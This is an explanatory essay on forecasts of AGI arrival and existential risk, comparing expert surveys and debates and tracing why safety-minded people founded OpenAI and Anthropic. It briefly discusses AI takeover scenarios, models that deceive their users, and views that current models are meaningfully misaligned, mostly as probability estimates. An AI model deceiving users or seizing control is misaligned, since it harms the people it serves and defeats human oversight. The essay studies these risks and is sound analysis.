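# AI timelines, the chance of a good outcome, and the choice to do capabilities work

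## The question and the terms it depends on

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when it will arrive and how likely it is to go well. Some who think AI may cause human extinction, or something about as bad, work at the companies that build it. Others who share this fear will not do such work and advise younger researchers against it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is an unusually explicit case. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He also gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk. His job is to help write the document that sets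 out Claude's character, which is only distantly related to making models more powerful, but he accepts that Anthropic plays some part in speeding up the race between companies. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like to be.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours found the same split when it asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take jobs that advance AI. Eleven answered. In its *Anonymous advice*, one respondent wishes the companies would slow down, yet thinks a junior researcher who can get a suitable job at one should probably take it. Another sees no plan that would keep AI from destroying the world, and tells readers to make sure their work does not contribute to that or else not to work. Neither estimates how likely a catastrophe is. The second respondent sounds gloomier, and a higher estimate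 may explain the refusal. But the two might also give similar odds and disagree about how much difference one more engineer makes.

### Timelines, AGI and transformative AI

A timeline is a person's forecast of when a certain kind of AI will arrive, usually the year by which they give it a 50 percent chance. People who name different years may be forecasting different kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, but the exact definition varies by source. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about "human-level AI", meaning a system that can do roughly 100 percent of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. This definition excludes physical work. Interviewees often said they preferred another definition and answered using that one.

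Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. Two of McLean's interviewees gave reasons to distinguish the two. Daniel Filan imagined Google with access to human-level language models, which he compared to hiring an infinite number of graduates. Google would soon run out of people to supervise them, and the models could not build phones or maintain servers, so it would still need its human staff. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance at about 40 percent that the first systems to automate most human labour will look much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others.

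### p(doom) and the chance of a good outcome

A risk estimate, or p(doom), is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list published estimates ranging from zero, by the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They warn that many of these people give no time frame and that they use "doom" to mean different events.

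This matters for their own list, which gives 46 percent for Paul Christiano, former head of the language model alignment team at OpenAI. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the separate events he gave probabilities for, where "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over, either the AI that humans build or a later one that it builds | 22% |
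| Most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% |

Takeover makes up less than half of the 46 percent. Extinction by other routes, such as a more destructive war, adds another 9 points. By subtraction, the last 15 points must be futures in which no AI takes over and humanity survives but has permanently ruined its prospects. Christiano's broadest figure therefore leaves a 54 percent chance that humanity has not ruined its future, which does not guarantee that the future is good. Treating the 20 percent as his p(doom) and subtracting it from one would wrongly credit him with an 80 percent chance of things going well.

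Grey and Segerie's definition of existential risk includes such futures. It covers the permanent disempowerment of humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, as well as extinction. Only some of these would be failures of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Under misuse, Grey and Segerie describe harms caused by the people giving the orders, where the system may work exactly as its designers intended. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator, so better alignment could make this danger worse by giving a would-be dictator a more obedient system.

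A person can therefore have a low p(doom) and still worry a great deal about the future. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 percent. It puts the chance of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at perhaps 8 percent, and says that most of the value humanity stands to lose would be lost in ways other than extinction.

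The arithmetic is simple enough:

P(good outcome) = (1 − p(doom)) × P(good outcome, given no doom)

Someone who has a p(doom) of 10 percent and thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of building a good world if it survives should put the chance of a good outcome at 45 percent. That 50 percent estimate also has to account for worlds where nobody ever builds advanced AI and humanity misses its benefits. Carlsmith is alarmed about AI, but he thinks civilisation will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come close to its full potential.

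### Risk over a century and risk if AGI comes soon

In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. According to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, he attributed about ten percentage points of that to unaligned AI. Ord's figure covers the whole century, including the possibility that nobody builds AGI, while Christiano's figures cover the ten years after powerful AI is built. If AGI has an even chance of arriving this century, and the danger comes only from AGI, a 10 percent risk over the century is a 20 percent risk given that AGI arrives. That is close to Christiano's 22 percent for takeover, even though the unadjusted figures differ by about a factor of two.

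The date of arrival can matter too. Take a person who gives AGI a 40 percent chance of coming within ten years, a 40 percent chance of coming later in the century and a 20 percent chance of not coming at all. Suppose they think an early arrival carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, because nobody will have had time to prepare, and a later one 5 percent. (These numbers are invented.) Their estimate for the century is

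0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

or 14 percent. Asked about AGI within the decade, the same person would say 30. For anyone deciding whether to help bring AGI sooner, the gap between 30 and 5 matters more than the 14: each percentage point of probability that moves from "later" to "soon" adds a quarter of a point to the total risk. This holds only if the speed itself causes the extra danger. If AGI would come soon only because it turned out to be easy to build, and easy-to-build AGI is dangerous on any schedule, slowing down would buy less than the sum suggests.

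### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research, engineering or business activity that mainly makes AI systems able to do more or brings more powerful ones sooner. An engineer who finds a way to train a large model with less computing power is doing capabilities work. So is a colleague who raises money for the next model. One respondent to 80,000 Hours said that jobs involving fundraising or hype are likely to do harm unless the person doing them really backs the company.

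Safety work is work mainly meant to reduce the harm AI systems may do. It includes alignment research. A researcher who tests a new model for signs that it deceives its users is doing safety work.

The same project can be both capabilities work and safety work, because the first is defined by its effects and the second by its aims. Training a language model to follow instructions, for example, makes it more likely to do what its user wants, which is alignment in the plain sense, and also makes it more useful and so easier to sell. One respondent to 80,000 Hours thought such training was fairly harmless because it does not much improve the underlying model's understanding of the world, which they considered a key source of the danger. Another pointed out that even a pure gain in safety can backfire if it encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have judged too risky.

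### How people worried about safety came to build AI

Work on safety and work on capabilities have overlapped since the leading AI companies were founded. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, called superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) "the number one risk for this century". When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), an introductory set of questions and answers, reports both facts second-hand.

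The record for OpenAI is fuller. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2015 he emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a project to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement" and financial rewards for researchers that would not depend on what they built. These and later messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

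Altman's argument assumes that nobody can prevent AI and that it matters who builds it first. Neither assumption is an estimate of the risk, so two people who both put p(doom) at 50 percent could act differently. One might accept both assumptions and found a company, while the other might reject the first and campaign for a ban.

More money was also available for building AI than for studying its risks. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey of the field for donors, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organisations then working on those risks, at about $1 million each. Three months later Musk urged Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, to announce OpenAI with a funding commitment of $1 billion. OpenAI's early job offers included a salary of $175,000.

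Objections came within days of the launch, some from people who shared the founders' fears. The blogger Scott Alexander opened *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) with a parable about a device that blows up half the planet unless its maker gets it exactly right. The leaders in the parable respond by sending every household instructions for building one. Altman had told an interviewer that many AIs would hold the occasional bad actor in check, much as the good majority of people do now. Alexander replied that both men were talking as if a mind a billion times more powerful than humanity were a household appliance. That reply also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*.

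A correspondent sent the essay to Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, in January 2016, warning that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another founder and the laboratory's leading scientist, granted Alexander's point that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help the unscrupulous. He replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that for the time being sharing research helped with recruitment.

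By 2017 the founders had begun to fear one another as well as Google. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that the company structure under discussion would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", a message that ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Their worry about who controls the AI would remain even if alignment succeeded perfectly. In the same email they admitted letting the thought of financial returns drive their decisions in the negotiation.

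Brockman still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a non-profit. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote in January 2018. Within the hour Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, argued that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that publishing research without competing might make matters worse. An earlier for-profit plan had irked one philanthropic funder, identified in the emails only as Holden, who may have offered more money if OpenAI dropped it. By March, Altman was working on a plan for large companies to invest, with returns capped at fifty times their stake.

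OpenAI published some of these emails to defend itself, and Tech Emails, an online archive, lists others as exhibits in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, so the selection reflects what each side wanted people to see. But the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence of motive than anything said since.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Grey and Segerie list Dario Amodei, its chief executive, with a p(doom) of 10 to 25 percent. Carlsmith, who joined the company, thinks that only the prospect of somebody else building superintelligence anyway can justify trying to build it. Altman wrote much the same thing to Musk ten years earlier. Carlsmith adds that people can also use this argument as cover for wanting to be part of the action.

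Other researchers concluded that building advanced AI was a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will almost certainly die, and they want a global ban. McLean's interviewees from the wider field also disagreed about what the AI safety movement had got wrong. Some named its support for the leading AGI companies and the race that resulted, while others named its calls for a pause in AI development. McLean could not get anyone from MIRI to take part, so his interviews probably understate the opposition to building advanced AI.

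### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys show what people believe only if those who answer resemble those who don't. Half of the people 80,000 Hours approached did not contribute, and everyone McLean interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Formal models can be used to work out what follows from a set of beliefs, such as how large a risk would justify a year's delay, but the results are unreliable if the initial estimates are bad. The evidence for people's reasons is their own testimony, which covers only the reasons they are willing to state, and Carlsmith says that salary, equity and the company of like-minded colleagues could bias his judgement.

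Case histories show what people did. Altman, for example, wrote that machine intelligence might end humanity, and within the year he helped found a laboratory to build it. His case cannot show whether a higher or lower estimate would have changed his mind. Answering that requires evidence from people with similar estimates who chose differently, or from people whose estimates changed while the job on offer stayed the same.

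## Surveys of what researchers expect

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invited gathering of leaders in the field of existential risk, asked attendees for their timelines and risk estimates. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Nine people gave 70 percent or more, which helped raise the mean to 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

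The question did not mention AI, so respondents also had to count any risk they saw from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. One wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. A respondent's estimate for AI alone can therefore be no higher than their answer to this question. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive.

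The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts it. The median respondent gave this a 50 percent chance by 2033. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody named a year after 2045. Forty-eight people also gave a year for a 25 percent chance, and the median was 2030.

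The people at the Summit agreed much more closely on a date than on the risk, but that doesn't mean any of them felt sure of the date. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI, gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2195. That range of 168 years is much wider than the 18 years spanned by the best guesses of everyone at the Summit, though his forecast was about a more powerful kind of AI.

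### Published AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish in the main AI conferences and journals. Unlike most people who attend a summit on existential risk, these researchers have not, as a group, already decided that the risk deserves their time.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gives a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047 that unaided machines can outperform people at every task, if science continues undisrupted. AI Impacts calls this high-level machine intelligence. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that respondents were told to think about feasibility rather than adoption, as the Summit's organisers had also instructed. AI Impacts also asked 1,321 of the researchers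 how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording and gives the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent.

AI Impacts sent out the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2047 to 2042. The median risk estimate had doubled to 10 percent,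 while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent.

The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few of them change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the 2024 risk question, 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more. If two in every hundred had answered a little lower, the median would have fallen below 10 percent. In the same pooled answers, 26 percent of respondents gave 25 percent or more, so about a quarter of these researchers were at least as worried as the median Summit respondent.

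The dates have moved further. The 50 percent year was 2061 in the first survey and still about 2060 in 2022. It then fell 13 years, to 2047, in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five, to 2042, in the fourteen months to December 2024. The Summit survey came fourteen months after that. If the AI Impacts date had fallen five more years by then, it would have been 2037, only four years later than the Summit's 2033. One interval is weak evidence of a trend, but the age of the data may explain at least part of the gap between the two groups.

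The wording of the question matters more than either. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and respondents gave a 50 percent chance by 2098. This is hard to reconcile with the 2042 answer, since a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. A similar gap appeared in 2023, when the two dates were 2047 and 2116. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may account for some of it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 data and advises against quoting a median year. It combines the answers to the two questions and suggests saying that experts give full automation a 20 percent chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

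Answers about risk have been less sensitive to phrasing. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method and notes that four differently worded questions about extinction-like outcomes got similar answers. But all four raised the idea of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that framing the question this way promotes the idea. Some evidence suggests that prompting affects answers, or at least that people can think a risk is real without having it on their minds. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when the question was open. The AI Impacts respondents also worried more about other things. Eighty-three percent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent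 for powerful AI with badly set goals.

The researchers also disagreed on whether AI development should slow down. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. But 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety, so some of those who chose a faster pace must also have wanted more safety research.

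### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also asks the same questions of superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, and members of the public. It asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

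The definition required a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a different test, which mentions top human performance.) Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80 percent. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a date of 2047.

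The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20 percent chance of no such agreement this century. To get an overall chance of 50 percent, the conditional chance has to reach

0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625

which is halfway between the 50 percent point in 2050 and the 75 percent point in 2065. The comparable date is therefore somewhere in the late 2050s, roughly a quarter of a century after the Summit's. (Medians of separate answers do not combine exactly, so this is an approximation.) The panel might also need some time to agree that AGI had arrived, and that would push the date back further.

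These experts still expect AI to matter a great deal before then. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, they gave an average 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity, and another 35 percent that it will rank higher, with agriculture or even the rise of humans. Their answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. So they seem to think AI could transform the world without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI, and someone who heard only "2050" might think them much more sceptical than they are.

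An earlier LEAP summary, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. A reader who checked the underlying report thought there was a very realistic chance that the summary had misreported the experts' answers.

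### What counted as AGI and as catastrophe

Some surveys set a much lower bar for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026, in which 22.3 percent said AGI already exists. The sample is small, but the definition of AGI probably matters as much as who answered.

| Survey | What has to exist | Result |
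|---|---|---|
| Summit, February 2026 | AI that can fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | 50% chance by 2033 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 50% chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
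| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training | 22.3% say it already exists |

Differences in definition don't easily explain why the Summit's date is so much earlier than LEAP's. The Summit's AGI has to do physical work and LEAP's does not, which should make the Summit's date later. Several Summit respondents said this requirement had pushed their dates back, and one would have named a date one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone. LEAP's test is stricter in that the AI has to beat very good professionals in every non-physical occupation, whereas the Summit's exempts a tenth of the economy. But this could explain a gap of two decades only if respondents expected the last few occupations to take that much longer, which would be an odd view.

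Definitions of catastrophe vary even more. In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks each more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. A single cyberattack could meet the survey's definition of catastrophe if it cost enough money.

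| Survey | What counts as catastrophe | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| MIT, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

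In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different event, AI causing the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a *Bloomberg* article. Unlike AI Impacts, the Institute would count a disaster that killed a billion people but left humanity able to recover, but it would not count a bloodless, permanent AI takeover, which AI Impacts would. Either probability could therefore be higher than the other.

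### Whether short timelines go with pessimism

Among the 59 Summit respondents, those who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.25 between expected AGI year and risk estimate. This is consistent with the view that an early arrival would leave too little time to prepare.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for:

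(−0.25)² = 0.0625

So timelines account for about 6 percent of the variance in risk, and the other 94 percent has to come from elsewhere. Suppose you had to guess each attendee's risk estimate. If you gave everyone the group's mean, your typical error would be 24.2 percentage points, the standard deviation of the answers. If you also knew when each of them expected AGI, and adjusted your guesses accordingly, your typical error would be

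24.2 × √(1 − 0.0625) ≈ 23.4

You would have gained less than one point. By the same calculation, a person who expects AGI one standard deviation earlier than average should give a risk about 6 points higher, which is a small difference in a group whose answers range from 5 to 95.

A Summit attendee's short timeline is therefore a poor guide to whether that person is pessimistic. Two attendees could both expect AGI in 2031 and disagree about whether anyone can make it safe. Attendees expressed this disagreement in memos they wrote for the event. Some thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had already substantially reduced the worrying signs in current models. Others thought that current models were meaningfully misaligned, in a way that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

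With 59 respondents, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the figure of −0.25 runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. The data are barely compatible with no link, and also compatible with one that accounts for nearly a quarter of the variance. The interval assumes that the respondents were a random sample, which they were not.

The link between short timelines and high risk estimates may well be stronger among AI researchers in general than in the Summit sample. Nobody in the sample put the 50 percent date for AGI after 2045 or the risk below 5 percent. Correlations usually shrink when a sample leaves out the extremes, and this one is missing people who expect AGI late this century and see little danger in it. Selective attendance could also hide part of the link. A person might attend because they think AGI is close, even if they are fairly hopeful, or because they think it will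 be deadly, even if they think it is far off. Someone with neither belief has little reason to attend, so short timelines and high risk estimates would go together less often among attendees than among researchers in general.

Comparisons between surveys fit the idea that short timelines make people pessimistic, but they don't establish it. The Summit group gives earlier dates and higher risk estimates than the published researchers, and between 2023 and 2024 the published researchers' dates moved earlier and their risk estimates rose. However, the groups differ in many other ways, and the news that made AGI look closer might have made AI look more dangerous for separate reasons.

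Timelines did divide the Summit respondents on what to do. The organisers asked whether the community working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The mean for misaligned AI takeover was −0.14, slightly towards fewer resources. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer and accounted for almost all of the negative result.

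The later group's answers don't show that it considers misalignment a minor danger. A person can think misalignment very dangerous and still believe that other problems need additional money more. The respondents as a whole strongly favoured more work on people using AI to seize power (+0.78, with 43 of the 59 asking for more), and one respondent said they had answered mainly according to which areas were most neglected. A critic of the survey also suspected that attendees had understood the question in two ways. Some may have imagined a fixed budget, so that they had to mark some areas down to mark others up, while others may have voted to expand everything.

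### Who was invited and who answered

The same critic's larger complaint was that the Summit had invited people partly because they shared a set of views. He associated these views with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with Constellation and Trajan House, two workplaces where many of its AI researchers meet. The organisers then recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle, several of which argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. They polled the attendees and presented the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

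One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for such views but doubted that the memos had made much difference. The organisers recommended some memos at the start but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and the memos on risks from aligned AI did well. He said many people had probably answered the survey before reading much of this material, though he did not have full data on that. The reply is a reasonable defence of the +0.78 for AI-enabled takeover. The memos are a less obvious problem for the risk and timeline figures, for which the choice of invitees matters more.

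Another critic named five groups whose thinking he considered distinct from that of the Summit's core: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AIs and institutions interact, and people around Anthropic, whom he described as more favourable to racing. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. It is hard to tell whether the absences raised or lowered the median, because the missing groups probably disagree with one another. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of 44 AI risk researchers, MIRI staff gave much higher risk estimates than others did. Academic researchers, however, would probably have lowered the median if they resemble the AI Impacts sample. Someone also pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms and do not expect AGI soon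 often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

The published figures cover only attendees who agreed to share their responses, and the organisers acknowledge that this adds a further bias. People with very high or embarrassingly low estimates might prefer not to have them published, even anonymously.

AI Impacts emails its survey to strangers instead of using a guest list, so its results depend on who answers. When Grace published *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, one reader objected that only 15 percent of those invited had taken part. Researchers who do not worry about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. In 2024 the response rate fell to 10 percent, and about half of those who answered gave a risk of at least 10 percent. The share among everyone invited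 could therefore be anywhere from about 5 percent, if none of the nonrespondents would have given a risk that high, to about 95 percent, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is likely. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about those groups, but the team could not compare response rates by how worried people were, because only the survey answers showed that. Surveys may also be biased towards early dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of experts may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

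Self-selection might make a large difference to survey results. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent for AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives several possible reasons for the gap besides self-selection. The organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, offered ranges where AI Impacts had asked for a number, and asked the question more than two years later. Even so, people who chose to attend an event about AI risk should not be treated as representative of any other group.

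None of these surveys gives a good picture of the people who build the most powerful systems. The researchers who ran the 2024 AI Impacts survey think it probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it looked for people to invite. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams were over-represented.

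## Why the estimates differ: tests and structured debates

Someone who gives an estimate of 5 percent in a survey on AI risk rarely has to explain it or defend it to someone who would say 50 percent. A few studies also ask for reasons. In two of them, people who disagreed discussed their disagreement for weeks or months so that the organisers could see whether either side would change its estimate.

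### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants gave forecasts and reasons, then refined both in teams. Participants could win prizes for giving good reasons.

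The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it scored participants on how well they predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. This method is called reciprocal scoring. People who do well at it may or may not be good at predicting the events themselves.

| Event | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
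| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, among those who answered a follow-up survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| The same people, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The last two rows test whether timelines explain the gap. If the groups disagreed only about when AGI would come, their estimates should have converged when they were told to assume it by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate rose more than fourfold and the experts' threefold, so the experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Timelines seem to account for some of the disagreement, but most of it is about what happens once AGI exists. The gap narrowed more when Hadshar's respondents assumed AGI by 2070 and looked ahead to 2200, with the superforecasters giving 3 percent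 and the experts 7.

Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by the rules of probability, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The explanation is plausible, but it could apply to both sides, because a superforecaster who gives 0.38 percent for 2100 is as safe from being proved wrong soon as an expert who gives 30 percent.

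Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Arguments about machine intelligence should not raise anyone's estimate for engineered diseases, so a general sense of how fragile the world is probably affects all three estimates.

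Readers of the announcement raised doubts about the experts. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, and one reader suspected that those who signed up were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Another reader pointed to a separate survey, where members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the question's format affected the tournament's participants less, but the institute hadn't tested this. The gap between 0.38 and 3 percent may partly reflect how people translate "very unlikely" into a number.

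The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and closer contact. It picked 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and given good reasons. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance above 10 percent. It found them through the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

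For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. The term covered extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people survive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to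 20 percent.

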